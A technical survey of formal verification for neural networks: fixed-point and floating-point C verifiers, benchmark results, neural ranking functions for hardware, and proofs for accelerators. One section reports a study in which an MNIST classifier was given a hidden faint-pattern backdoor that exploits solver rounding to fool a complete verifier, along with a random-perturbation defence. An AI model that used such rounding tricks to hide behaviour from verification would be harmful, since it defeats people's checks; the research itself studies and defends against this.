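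Adding 1 causes this. Neighbouring 32-bit floats differ by u = 2⁻²⁰ just above 15, but by 2u just above 16. The sums 16 + u and 16 + 3u therefore each lie exactly halfway between two floats, and the machine rounds each to the float with the even significand.

| x | \|x\| + 1, exact | \|x\| + 1, rounded | SoftSign in 32-bit floats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + u | 16 + u | 16 | 0.9375 + 2⁻²⁴ |
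| 15 + 2u | 16 + 2u | 16 + 2u | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3u | 16 + 3u | 16 + 4u | 0.9375 − 2⁻²⁴ |

In the last row the denominator is slightly too large, which lowers the quotient by one float. A drop of 0.00000006 will rarely change a classification, but it invalidates any proof that checks only the two ends of an input range and relies on the function rising in between.

### Fixed-point networks as C programs

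Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, applied this approach to quantized networks. They used ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C. Song, Manino and colleagues (2021), in *QNNVerifier*, turned the method into an open-source tool with five steps:

1. The tool converts the network to C.
2. The developer adds the property as `assume` and `assert` statements.
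3. Frama-C, a separate analysis program, computes an interval for every neuron, and the tool inserts these intervals as further `assume` statements.
4. The tool replaces the arithmetic with fixed-point functions and the smooth activation functions with lookup tables.
5. ESBMC searches for a counterexample.

Fixed-point functions such as `fxp_add` and `fxp_mult` reproduce the chosen format in C. They match the device exactly if it converts, rounds and overflows in the same way. A difference in rounding can change whether a property holds. In an example from Sena and colleagues, a network computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), and its output must be at least 2.7. For the inputs 0.749 and 0.498, the idealized output is 2.745. With six fractional bits, truncating the inputs to 47/64 and 31/64 gives 2.6875 (the paper prints 2.6867), which violates the property. A device that rounds the inputs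 to the nearest values, 48/64 and 32/64, outputs 2.75 and satisfies it.

**Lookup tables.** Sena and colleagues prove that a table with N evenly spaced entries has an error of at most ε if

N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε,

where L is the length of the input range and λ the Lipschitz constant of the activation function. The sigmoid has λ = 0.25, so an error of 0.01 between −20 and 20 takes 1,001 entries. But ESBMC then verifies the network with the table in it. If the device computes the sigmoid some other way, the proof does not carry over, because the formula allows only the table's value and not every value within ε of it.

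Sena and colleagues acknowledge that the tables can lead to wrong verdicts in both directions, and they advise keeping the tables' error far below the step of the fixed-point format. QNNVerifier's tables have an error of up to 0.002, which is small next to a step of 1/16 but about 130 times the step of a 32-bit format with 16 fractional bits.

In tests on 156 properties, refining the tables from steps of 0.1 to steps of 0.01 changed one verdict from "violated" to "holds". With steps of 0.001, ESBMC ran out of memory on 66 properties, including all 62 for which it had previously found a counterexample. The researchers settled on 0.01 and confirmed the counterexamples by running the original networks without tables, but they had no comparable check for the proofs.

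An interval inserted with `assume` is harmless if it contains every value that the neuron can take in the verified program. If it is too narrow, it discards possible runs. In the example above, the first neuron's value is 0.004 in real arithmetic but 1/64, or about 0.016, after the inputs are truncated. An `assume` that limits this neuron to 0.005 would discard the only run, and ESBMC would report that the property holds. Frama-C therefore has to analyse the program after it is converted to fixed point. Sena and colleagues describe this order in their worked example, but the steps listed for QNNVerifier put Frama-C before the fixed-point functions.

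The intervals made some proofs up to a hundred times faster, but they did not speed up the search for counterexamples.

ESBMC simplifies expressions and removes statements that cannot affect the assertion, without changing the verdict. Without expression simplification, it could not check any property within 128 gigabytes of memory. ESBMC also rearranges long sums into balanced trees. This is safe for fixed-point addition that wraps around on overflow, but it can change the result when addition saturates or uses floating point.

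In these runs, Sena and colleagues also switched off ESBMC's checks for invalid pointers, array bounds and division by zero, and set it to treat every memory allocation as successful. Their proofs therefore depend on the code having no such errors.

Most of the networks were tiny. One classified irises from four measurements with seven hidden neurons, and another recognized vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images. For the iris network, every property held at 6 bits, but that format had no fractional bits, so inputs between 0 and 1 could only be 0 or 1. One property held at 6 bits, failed at 7, held at 8, failed from 9 to 11 and held from 12 upwards, a pattern similar to that of the image classifiers of Giacobbe and colleagues.

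The largest test covered one property of the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks. ESBMC proved it for all 45, while Marabou, which verifies the idealized networks, ran out of time on 13. However, the two tools verified different functions. ESBMC checked fixed-point versions that used 32-bit numbers with only 4 bits after the binary point, so any weight smaller than 1/16 in magnitude became either 0 or 1/16 in magnitude. Such coarse weights may have made the problem easier.

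### 912 programs with known verdicts

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs, to find out how far software verifiers can be trusted on such code. The programs range from single calls to `math.h` to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. All use 32-bit floats, and the property being checked holds in about half of them. The last column of the table gives the average share of tasks that the eight verifiers solved correctly.

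| Category | Holds | Violated | Source of the verdict | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 43 | 43 | construction | 42% |
| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | brute force | 25% |
| Maths functions | 42 | 16 | brute force | 16% |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 54 | 54 | construction | 9.8% |
| Networks encoding SAT formulas | 48 | 48 | construction | 7.6% |
| Polynomial approximation | 48 | 48 | brute force | 6.6% |
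| Hopfield networks | 46 | 34 | construction | 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 103 | 193 | counterexamples | 3% |
| Probability density | 22 | 13 | counterexamples | 0% |

Brute force means running the code on every possible 32-bit input. "Construction" covers several methods. For the SAT networks, Manino and colleagues either chose a solution and then added only clauses it satisfies, or started from a contradiction and split its clauses into longer ones. For the Lipschitz-bounded networks, they used an architecture whose output cannot change faster than its input.

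The last two categories come from the competition for verifiers of idealized networks. Manino and colleagues reran its counterexamples on the C code and dropped two tasks whose counterexamples no longer worked. For the 125 tasks in these categories where the property is supposed to hold, they had to trust verdicts about the idealized networks.

A few other verdicts also depend on assumptions. The brute-force results for maths functions rely on a correctly rounded library. The bounds for Hopfield networks come from running the two extreme inputs and assuming monotonicity. SoftSign is not monotonic in 32-bit floats, so a bound with no slack could be wrong by a rounding error. Such cases are probably rare, but an earlier version contained a Hopfield task with the wrong verdict because an output that should have reached 1 stayed slightly below it.

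### Eight verifiers

Each verifier ran with the settings its developers had chosen for the 2024 software verification competition, and had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. The right half of the table shows a second experiment, in which Manino and colleagues added the source code of the MUSL maths library to each program.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict | Correct with MUSL | Wrong with MUSL |
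|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 | 354 | 25 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 | 147 | 3 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 | 123 | 5 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 | 46 | 45 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 | 46 | 17 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 | 0 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 | 0 | 0 |

Without the library code, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11% of all cases and a wrong one in 3%. The wrong verdicts were a small share of all cases only because the tools rarely reached a verdict. Of the 1,018 verdicts they gave, 225 (22%) were wrong.

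CBMC answered most often. All 121 of its errors were false alarms, mostly from the maths library. CBMC has no code for most of the library's functions, so it assumes that a call can return any float, or any float in a plausible range, such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. With this over-approximation, a counterexample may depend on a value that the real function never returns. UAutomizer can recognize such cases and answer "unknown", but it still raised 12 false alarms.

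CBMC also raised 24 false alarms on the SAT networks, which the library does not explain because these networks use only ReLU. CBMC prints the input for each alarm, so Manino and colleagues could run those inputs through the compiled code, and the outputs did not violate the property. PeSCo's ten errors are more dangerous because in each case PeSCo reported that a violated property holds, and running the program on a few inputs may not expose the mistake.

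ESBMC made no mistakes in this setting but left 750 tasks unsolved, 539 for lack of time and 211 for lack of memory. The paper's authors all work on ESBMC, but they say they left it unchanged for the study. ESBMC solved 72 of the 86 tasks with single layers but only 38 with whole networks, nearly all of them very small. It solved all 12 SAT networks with five input variables, 4 of the 12 with eight, and none of the larger ones. Only CBMC solved any reinforcement learning tasks (80 of 296), and no tool solved a probability density task. The networks in these tasks have only 64 to 512 neurons, a size that verifiers for idealized networks can handle.

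### Supplying the maths library

Adding the MUSL code removed nearly all of Pinaka's false alarms and four fifths of CBMC's, while losing few correct verdicts. Manino and colleagues conclude that the experiment brought no visible improvement. That is fair for the number of solved tasks but understates how much more trustworthy these two tools' alarms became.

The extra code did not improve the other verifiers' results and sometimes made them worse. ESBMC, which already uses parts of MUSL internally, solved fewer tasks and produced three false alarms when the same functions appeared in the program. CPAChecker and PeSCo returned more verdicts, but most of the additional ones were wrong. UAutomizer, 2LS and DIVINE returned no verdict for any program, even those that never call the library.

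A second library, CORE-MATH, rounds correctly and has formally verified algorithms, but some of its functions calculate in 64 or 128 bits. CBMC still raised 69 false alarms with this library, perhaps partly because Manino and colleagues had to leave out the square root, sine and cosine. The resulting proof applies to a device that uses the same library the developer supplies.

### Nine years of ESBMC, and the 2026 competition

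Manino and colleagues also ran each year's competition version of ESBMC on the 912 tasks.

| Version | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 110 | 170 | 166 | 211 | 421 | 436 | 162 | 231 | 114 |
| Wrong | 83 | 123 | 123 | 115 | 315 | 295 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The 2023 version of ESBMC gave the most correct verdicts, but a programming error in one of its proof methods made it declare many programs safe without good reason. About half of the programs are safe, so it was often right. Nobody noticed the error until the first version of NeuroCodeBench appeared in 2023. The developers then repaired ESBMC, and other teams fixed their tools before the 2024 competition, the first to use the benchmark. The second version of NeuroCodeBench, introduced in late 2025, had a smaller effect.

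*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that SV-COMP, the largest competition for software verifiers, ran 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks in 2026. The neural network programs belong to a floating-point category of 1,400 tasks, according to SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* (2026). The published scores are for the whole category, not for the neural networks alone. A verifier earns two points for a proof and one for a counterexample, and loses many points for a wrong answer.

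In the SV-COMP (2026) results, ESBMC came first in this category with 1,009 of 2,371 possible points. CPAChecker scored 824 and UAutomizer 757. CBMC scored −785 and Pinaka −351, so false alarms remained a problem for both, though neither entry had an active team. Despite ranking first, the 2026 version of ESBMC solved only half as many NeuroCodeBench tasks as the 2025 version.

In most categories where a tool must show that a program never reaches an error, SV-COMP requires every proof to come with a witness that a second program can check. Beyer and Strejček's overview of witness formats shows that the floating-point category supports witnesses only for counterexamples. The organizers can still compare a claim that a property holds with the known verdict, but a developer with a new network has no known verdict.

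## Hardware designs checked over bounded and unbounded time

A digital circuit runs for as long as it has power, so a checker cannot unroll its whole execution as it can for the C code of a feed-forward network. The checker must cover the steps beyond the unrolled ones in some other way.

### Circuits as transition systems

A circuit stores its state in registers. At each tick of the clock, it computes new register values from the old ones and the current inputs. A transition system describes this with four parts:

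- a state s of n bits,
- a set I of initial states,
- a next-state function N, where s′ = N(s, x) is the state that follows s on input x,
- a set B of bad states, which the circuit must never reach.

Designers usually write N in a language such as SystemVerilog at the register-transfer level (RTL), where the code states what each register holds after the next clock tick. RTL operations act on machine words, so they translate directly into bit-vector formulas.

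Bounded model checking makes k copies of N and asks whether a run of at most k steps can reach a bad state:

I(s₀) ∧ s₁ = N(s₀, x₀) ∧ … ∧ sₖ = N(sₖ₋₁, xₖ₋₁) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)).

For example, an 8-bit counter might start at 0, add 1 at every tick and have 200 as its only bad state. The formula for k = 100 covers the values 0 to 100 and has no solution. The formula for k = 199 has none either, but for k = 200 the solver finds the error. Finding no error up to depth k does not rule out one at step k + 1, because the formula has no variable for that state.

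Some finite depth is always enough to cover every reachable state of a finite circuit. The shortest run to a state never visits any state twice, because the loop between the two visits could be cut out. A circuit with n state bits has 2ⁿ states, so every reachable state is at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps away. This bound is 255 steps for the counter but more than 4 billion for a circuit with 32 state bits, and real designs often have thousands of state bits. Many circuits need far fewer steps, but an engineer who wants to stop earlier has to prove that it is safe.

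### Invariants and ranking functions

An inductive invariant replaces the long unrolling with a claim about a single step. It is a set J of states that satisfies three conditions:

- I(s) ⟹ J(s)
- J(s) ∧ s′ = N(s, x) ⟹ J(s′)
- J(s) ⟹ ¬B(s)

The circuit starts in J, no step leaves J, and J contains no bad state, so the circuit is safe forever.

Suppose a second 8-bit counter returns to 0 after 150 and otherwise adds 1. It never reaches 200, but "the value is not 200" is not an inductive invariant, because 199 satisfies it and the next value is 200. The counter never reaches 199 either, but the one-step formula does not encode that fact. The stronger claim "the value is at most 150" is inductive because it holds at 0 and each step preserves it, and it excludes 200. The solver needs one copy of the circuit instead of 150, and would still need only one for a 64-bit version of the counter. The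 hard part is finding such an invariant. Vehicle controllers need the same kind of invariant, with positions and speeds as the state.

Other properties require an event to keep happening, such as a display refreshing. A display that has not refreshed for 1,000 ticks may still refresh at the next one, so only an infinite run can violate such a property. A ranking function can rule out these runs by assigning each state a number that falls on every step where the event does not happen and that cannot fall forever. For the second counter and the event "the value returns to 0", V(c) = 255 − c works. It falls by 1 on every step that does not return to 0 and is never negative, so the counter must keep returning to 0.

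### A neural network as the proof

*Neural Model Checking* trains small neural networks to act as ranking functions for circuits. Each network serves as a proof about the circuit being verified. The experiments use ordinary hardware, such as display controllers.

The method first translates the negated property into an automaton that runs alongside the circuit and watches for a violation. Some of the automaton's states are marked as fair, and the circuit violates the property exactly when some run can visit fair states infinitely often. Let r stand for the register values and q for the automaton's state. A ranking function V must satisfy two conditions on every joint step from (r, q) to (r′, q′):

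- V(r, q) ≥ V(r′, q′)
- V(r, q) > V(r′, q′) if q is fair

V never increases along a run, and it decreases at every fair state. Since it can decrease only finitely many times, no run visits fair states infinitely often, so the property holds over unbounded time.

The paper's example is a controller that fills a buffer with seven packets, empties it and starts again. The buffer should be full again and again, and also empty again and again. One fair state of the automaton stands for the suspicion that the buffer will never be full from now on. Its rank is the number of steps until the buffer is next full, plus 1:

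| Packets in the buffer | 0 | 1 | … | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | … | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 8 | 7 | … | 2 | 1 | 14 | 13 | … | 9 | 8 |

The conditions do not apply to the jump from 1 to 14, although it appears to violate both. The jump starts from a full buffer, where the automaton has no step.

To find such a function, the method simulates the circuit from random starting states and collects pairs of successive states. The network takes the register values as inputs and has two hidden layers of 8 and 5 ReLU-N neurons, with separate weights for each state of the automaton. The training loss for one step is

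ReLU(V(r′, q′) − V(r, q) + ε·F(q)),

where F(q) is 1 for fair states and 0 for others, and ε is a small positive number. In most machine learning a low loss is good enough, but here it has to reach exactly zero, because any remainder means that a step in the data breaks a condition.

Zero loss covers only the sampled steps. The method therefore multiplies the weights and biases by 2ᶠ, cuts off the fractions, and gives the resulting integer network Ṽ to the bit-vector solver Bitwuzla. The query asks for any step of the circuit and automaton with

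Ṽ(r, q) − F(q) < Ṽ(r′, q′).

If there is no such step, the property is proved. Otherwise the method adds the step to the training data and trains again. The query covers all register values, including those the circuit never reaches, so it is stricter than necessary. A solution refutes only the candidate network, so the method can't disprove a property. If training keeps failing, an engineer doesn't learn whether the circuit is faulty.

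### Why quantization error does no harm

Rounding can erase a decrease in a ranking function. Suppose the trained network's rank falls from 2.9 to 2.3 on a step that requires a decrease. Truncating to whole numbers turns both values into 2, so the solver returns the step as a counterexample. With f = 4 fractional bits, the values become 46 and 36, and the decrease survives. Rounding can therefore force another attempt, but it never produces a false proof.

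Proving a circuit's property requires only some function that satisfies the two conditions. The quantized network is that function, and the solver checks it directly. The original network served only to find it, so the proof needs no bound on the difference between the two networks. A proof about a classifier does need such a bound, like the d of the score rule, when the arithmetic changes, because it has to hold for the classifier that the device runs. An overflow inside the quantized network would be harmless, because every state would still have exactly one rank, but the final subtraction and comparison must not overflow.

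The encoding still uses words wide enough to avoid overflow, and it rewrites the sums to help the solver. Negative numbers slowed Bitwuzla down considerably, so the encoding groups the weights by sign. For the weights 3, −5 and 2, it computes

(3x₁ + 2x₃) − 5x₂,

where everything is non-negative until the single subtraction at the end. It then replaces each product with shifts and additions, as in the 5x neuron.

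### 194 tasks on ten designs

The benchmark has 194 tasks based on ten common designs with registers of different sizes. A typical property is that if the reset signal eventually stays off, some other signal appears again and again. Each tool had five hours per task. ABC and nuXmv are leading academic model checkers, and tool X is an unnamed commercial one.

| Designs | Tasks | Neural method | ABC | nuXmv | Tool X |
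|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, seven-segment display, Gray counter | 95 | 95 | 27 | 58 | 59 |
| VGA display controller | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| UART transmitter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Five other designs | 79 | 75 | 17 | 46 | 77 |
| Total | 194 | 180 | 57 | 117 | 156 |

A second commercial tool completed none of the tasks. The neural method was faster than both academic tools on 67% of the tasks, and at least ten times faster on 34%.

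Its lead over tool X comes entirely from the three designs in the first row, on tasks with a two-part property, such as a signal that must keep switching on and then off again. Tool X solved only 17 of these 53 tasks, though it solved every task on the same designs whose property involves a single recurring signal. Tool X could have come out ahead on a benchmark with fewer two-part properties.

On the VGA controller, training got stuck before the loss reached zero. A variant with one network for all the automaton's states solved nine of the ten VGA tasks but failed on 61% of the whole benchmark. The UART transmitter does no arithmetic on its large data register. The academic tools and tool X finished the UART tasks within seconds, while the neural method took up to half an hour.

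Most successful training runs took less than five minutes, and only four tasks needed retraining after a counterexample. The solver's check usually took longer than the training, which limits the size of the network. The method completed 93% of the tasks with the standard network size, 74% with hidden layers of 15 and 8 neurons, and 25% with hidden layers of 3 and 2 neurons.

### An encoding that adds and removes nothing

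The formula for the circuit is more constrained than the ranking function, because if it omits a step that the circuit can take, the rank may rise on that step without the solver detecting it. *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely when a formula correctly describes a system's runs. In this framework, language models design circuits together with reference models, programs that compute the expected outputs. The framework scores both by testing them, and an optional analysis then determines which events, such as a failed assertion, can occur within a fixed number of steps.

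This analysis needs an exact bounded encoding. Every state, input and output gets its own bit string, and the formula holds for a sequence of bit strings exactly when the values they represent form an allowed run. The translation must not add or remove initial states, steps, runs or events.

A controller might encode its states "idle", "load" and "compute" as 00, 01 and 10, leaving 11 unused. A formula that allows 11 adds behaviour, so the solver may report an error that the controller can't produce. A formula that omits a reset during "compute" removes behaviour, so the solver may report that a real error is unreachable. An over-approximation is enough to prove that an error is unreachable, but an exact encoding also ensures that any error the solver finds is real.

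An exact encoding requires finitely many possible values at each step. This is not guaranteed in BEHAVE, where reference models may use whole numbers of any size. For example, the total in a model that adds up 8-bit inputs can grow without limit over unlimited time, but after N steps it is at most 255N. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate finite set of states for each step. If the analysis cannot construct these sets, it returns "Refused" instead of approximating. It also does not support circuits with writable internal memories, which excludes many neural network accelerators.

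The analysis first checks that at least one allowed run exists, because contradictory assumptions would make every error unreachable. It then gives each event one of three labels. "Reached" requires a recorded run of the actual design that triggers the event, either from the earlier tests or from replaying a solution found by the solver. "Bounded-unreachable" means that no allowed run within the limit triggers the event. With a limit of 100 steps, for example, the event of the first counter reaching 200 would be bounded-unreachable. "Unresolved" means that the solver did not finish. The labels also depend on the RTL translator reproducing each step faithfully.

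### Tests and proofs for accelerator components

Developers of neural network hardware often compare its outputs with those of software on test inputs. *Design and Implementation of BNN-Based Object Detection on FPGA* (2026) does this for a network with one-bit weights on an FPGA, a chip whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture. On one image, the final outputs of the simulated circuit and the software had a correlation of 0.999964 and differed by 0.02 on average. *BitLogic* (2026) ran the full test set through its simulated circuits, which always chose the same class as the software. Neither comparison rules out a mismatch on another input.

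An equivalence check asks a solver for an input on which two designs give different outputs. If none exists, the designs agree on all inputs. In *EquivFusion*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a PyTorch dot product of two vectors, each with two 8-bit numbers, with a circuit made of logic gates. The solver proved the two versions equal for 8-bit outputs but found a counterexample for 32-bit outputs. The tool traced the counterexample to how the circuit extends intermediate values to more bits.

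The 8-bit check could not have exposed this difference, because the lowest 8 bits of a sum or product do not depend on how the upper bits were filled. For example, the string 11111111 becomes −1 if we fill the new upper bits with copies of the sign bit, and 255 if we fill them with zeros. Doubling these values gives −2 and 510, which both end in 11111110 in binary.

For circuits that take several clock cycles, Zhu and colleagues unroll the design for a fixed number of cycles, k. This check is complete if every computation finishes within k cycles and leaves no state that affects the next one, because the k copies then cover every computation, however long the chip runs.

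*FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies such checks to RTL that language models write for adders, multipliers and other arithmetic units. A checker compares each module with a C program over the required number of ticks. When the two differ, the models use the counterexample to repair the code. The units handle 16-bit floating point and HiFloat8, an 8-bit format for AI chips, and the largest has more than 1,000 lines of RTL. Many modules were wrong at the first attempt, but most runs ended with a module proved to match its C program. Any error in the C program would pass into the circuit.

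Checking a whole accelerator also requires a precise description of what its instructions do, and most designs lack one. *TensorLift* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extracts this description from the RTL. For one processing element of Gemmini, an open-source accelerator with a 16 × 16 grid of such elements, the first extraction gives 686 lines of bit operations. The tool reduces these to 49 lines, whose core is a multiplication, an addition and a clamp. The solver Z3 proved that the simplified descriptions of the main computing and data-movement operations match the extracted ones. For the remaining operations, Gao and colleagues relied on tests against a simulator.

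### A full layer on a speech recognition accelerator

The most demanding of these recent proofs covers complete operations, including all their loops. When a compiler prepares a network for an accelerator, it replaces a layer of the program with a few commands to the chip. In *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026) prove that the commands compute the same result as the layer they replace. Their tool, Bolt, uses formal models of two open-source accelerators, FlexASR for speech recognition and HLSCNN for convolutions.

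Gaonkar and colleagues' hardest case is the linear layer on FlexASR. It takes 5 loops in software, while the hardware model has 28, nested up to seven deep. The hardware spreads the weights and inputs over many buffers. They say bounded model checkers run out of resources before unrolling all these loops.

Bolt instead runs both versions in lockstep and uses an invariant for each loop. Suppose the software computes s = s + w·x and the hardware computes a = a + m·v. The invariant is that s equals a, and that each weight and input equals the buffer entry holding its copy. If this is true before an iteration, both sides add the same product, so it is still true afterwards.

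Much of the work is manual. For the linear layer, the user rearranged the software's loops in 29 steps to match the hardware, described how the software's data correspond to the hardware's, and added 25 invariants. Z3 then checked 15 queries. A wrong invariant cannot cause a false proof because it makes the check fail, but an incorrect rule for rearranging the software could.

The table gives the verification times in seconds for three sizes of each operation, with a limit of six hours.

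| Operation | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer (FlexASR) | 423 | 18,351 | timeout |
| Convolution (HLSCNN) | 413 | timeout | not reported |
| Convolution added to earlier results (HLSCNN) | 4 | 7,750 | 20,579 |

The small linear layer has 16 inputs and 16 outputs over 4 time steps, which takes 1,024 multiplications. The medium one takes 8,192 and the large one 65,536. Three FlexASR pooling operations, which combine neighbouring values into one, each took five to seven minutes to check at their largest size. The second kind of convolution was probably easier because the partial sums in software and hardware always match, so it needs fewer invariants.

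Each proof applies only to the size tested, so a proof for 32 inputs does not cover 33. An invariant could in principle cover a loop of any length, but the buffer addresses contain products of the sizes, and solvers handle such products badly when the sizes are unknown. Bolt therefore uses fixed sizes. Gaonkar and colleagues hope to prove all sizes at once with the proof assistant Lean.

Bolt also does not verify the arithmetic. It treats FlexASR's addition and multiplication, in both the hardware and the software, as unknown functions that return the same output whenever they get the same inputs. The proof shows that the right numbers reach the right operations in the right order, but it would miss a faulty multiplier because the fault would appear on both sides. Equivalence checks of single arithmetic units, such as those in *FormalRTL*, could catch such faults if they covered FlexASR's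 number formats. Even then, the proof would describe the layer in the accelerator's arithmetic, so a developer who trained the network in floating point would still have to bound the difference between the two kinds of arithmetic.

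## Verified networks that fail in floating-point arithmetic

The difference between the idealized network and the deployed network is hardest to bound in floating point, because a floating-point sum depends on the number format and the order of the additions. Researchers have used these effects to find networks that misclassify inputs for which a verifier had proved robustness.

### Sums that depend on precision and order

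A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, counting the leading 1 that the machine doesn't store. From 2²⁴ upwards, neighbouring numbers are therefore at least 2 apart, and 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two of them. The usual rounding rule picks the one whose last bit is 0, which is 2²⁴, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ leaves it unchanged. The same thing happens at 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic, which has 53 significant bits.

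| Sum, computed from left to right | 32-bit result | 64-bit result |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 | 1 |
| 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ | 0 | 0 |
| 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 | 1 | 1 |

The terms in ordinary networks are closer in size, so each addition loses much less precision. But a neuron with 784 inputs needs hundreds of additions, and later layers can magnify the error. The order of the additions can also vary widely, since just ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, even if a + b and b + a count as the same.

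### Images at the edge of a proof

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard looked for inputs on which real software contradicts a verifier. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that writes a ReLU network as an integer program and solves it with Gurobi. Their two networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, each had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, followed by layers of 100 and 10 neurons. The networks were provably robust on 94.63% of the MNIST test images for changes of up to 0.1, and on 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 2/255.

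Some proofs of robustness must be fragile. For an image x, let m*(x) be the smallest margin of the idealized network on any allowed variation of x. The network is robust at x if m*(x) is positive. As x changes gradually from a robust image into one that the network assigns to another class, m* changes continuously from positive to negative, so it takes every small positive value on the way. Some image therefore has, for example, m*(x) = 0.0000001. A complete verifier correctly reports that the idealized network is robust there, but a rounding error of one millionth can change the class.

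Jia and Rinard found such images by dimming test images until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They then made tiny random changes near the weakest point to search for a misclassified variation. Rounding made this search possible because it caused the scores to jump irregularly when a single pixel changed by less than a millionth, even though no ReLU switched on or off.

They repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. The table shows the number of images, out of 32 per dataset, for which the search succeeded.

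| Convolution method | Processor | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| matrix multiplication | CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch's default | CPU | 3 | 12 |
| matrix multiplication | GPU | 1 | 7 |
| implicit matrix multiplication | GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd algorithm | GPU | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of these successes. Many searches failed because the verifier ran out of time before they had come close enough to the edge. The search found a misclassified image in all 35 cases where the software's margin at the starting point was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of these, the starting point was already misclassified.

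These results refute the verifier's guarantee, but they provide little evidence about ordinary images. Jia and Rinard chose both the image and its variation, and tuned the brightness and the pixel values in steps far smaller than one grey level. A device that accepts only 8-bit images would never receive such finely tuned inputs.

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of verifying changes of up to 0.1 but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. They argue that the small reduction may not outweigh the rounding error, and that whoever supplies the weights can scale the scores at will. The score rule addresses the problem directly by requiring a margin above 2d, but applying it requires a proven value of d.

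An incomplete verifier's loose bounds can accidentally protect it from giving false proofs. CROWN, which bounds each neuron with straight lines, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose for such small margins. But CROWN did give a false proof for a network whose weights Jia and Rinard had chosen to cause one, and they found misclassified inputs for all five implementations.

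### Rounding errors inside the solver

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding in the verifier itself. Their attack breaks the condition that the solver's answer must be correct, one of the five conditions for a proof about a real system. MIPVerify passes its constraints to a general-purpose solver, which rearranges them in ways users can't control. The solver may therefore add the same numbers in a different order from the network and round the result differently, even if both use 64-bit arithmetic.

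Zombori and colleagues designed a tiny network with one input, in which a rounding error completely changes the output. They created 8,500 variants and used MIPVerify to check whether the class could change anywhere in the input range. MIPVerify wrongly ruled this out for every variant, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK. These networks contained conspicuously large weights, but all three solvers also gave wrong results in nearly every case for versions without such weights.

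They also modified an MNIST classifier so that a faint pattern in the image makes it choose the wrong class. The pattern was well within the allowed change of 0.1, so a correct verifier would have found a misclassified variation for 100% of the test images. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

The proposed defence is to change every weight by a tiny random amount before verification. Unmanipulated networks tolerate this well. With relative changes of up to 10⁻⁹, the original classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11%. The manipulation depends on large numbers cancelling exactly, so the random changes disturb it. In about half of the changed networks, the hidden behaviour is permanently off, and in the other half it still works but the verifier can detect it. With changes of up to 10⁻⁹, MIPVerify detected the problem for 98.3% of the test images. A developer should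 deploy the changed network, because the verdict applies to that one.

The defence works against this particular manipulation, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible. Using a more precise solver doesn't solve the problem in general either, because an attacker can exploit a rounding error that occurs on the device but not in the solver.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

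In 2025, Szász and colleagues showed that even verifiers with careful arithmetic can give false guarantees. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of the idealized network, even though the verifier itself computes in floating point. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce in its environment, including outputs that vary from run to run.

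Outward rounding is the standard way to achieve theoretical soundness. The verifier rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact value. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that rounds this way and states that the tool is sound with respect to real arithmetic. The sound mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off to save time.

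The three-term sums show why this is not enough. Suppose a verifier computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic. No step needs rounding, so the interval contains only 1, the exact result. A device that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ outputs 0, which lies outside the interval.

A difference in precision causes the same problem. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, a 64-bit verifier again obtains an interval containing only 1, while a 32-bit device outputs 0. If the verifier computed in 32 bits and in the same order, it would first obtain the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2 and then the one from 0 to 2, which contains the device's output. More precise arithmetic in the verifier tightens the interval around the exact value and can exclude the value the device computes.

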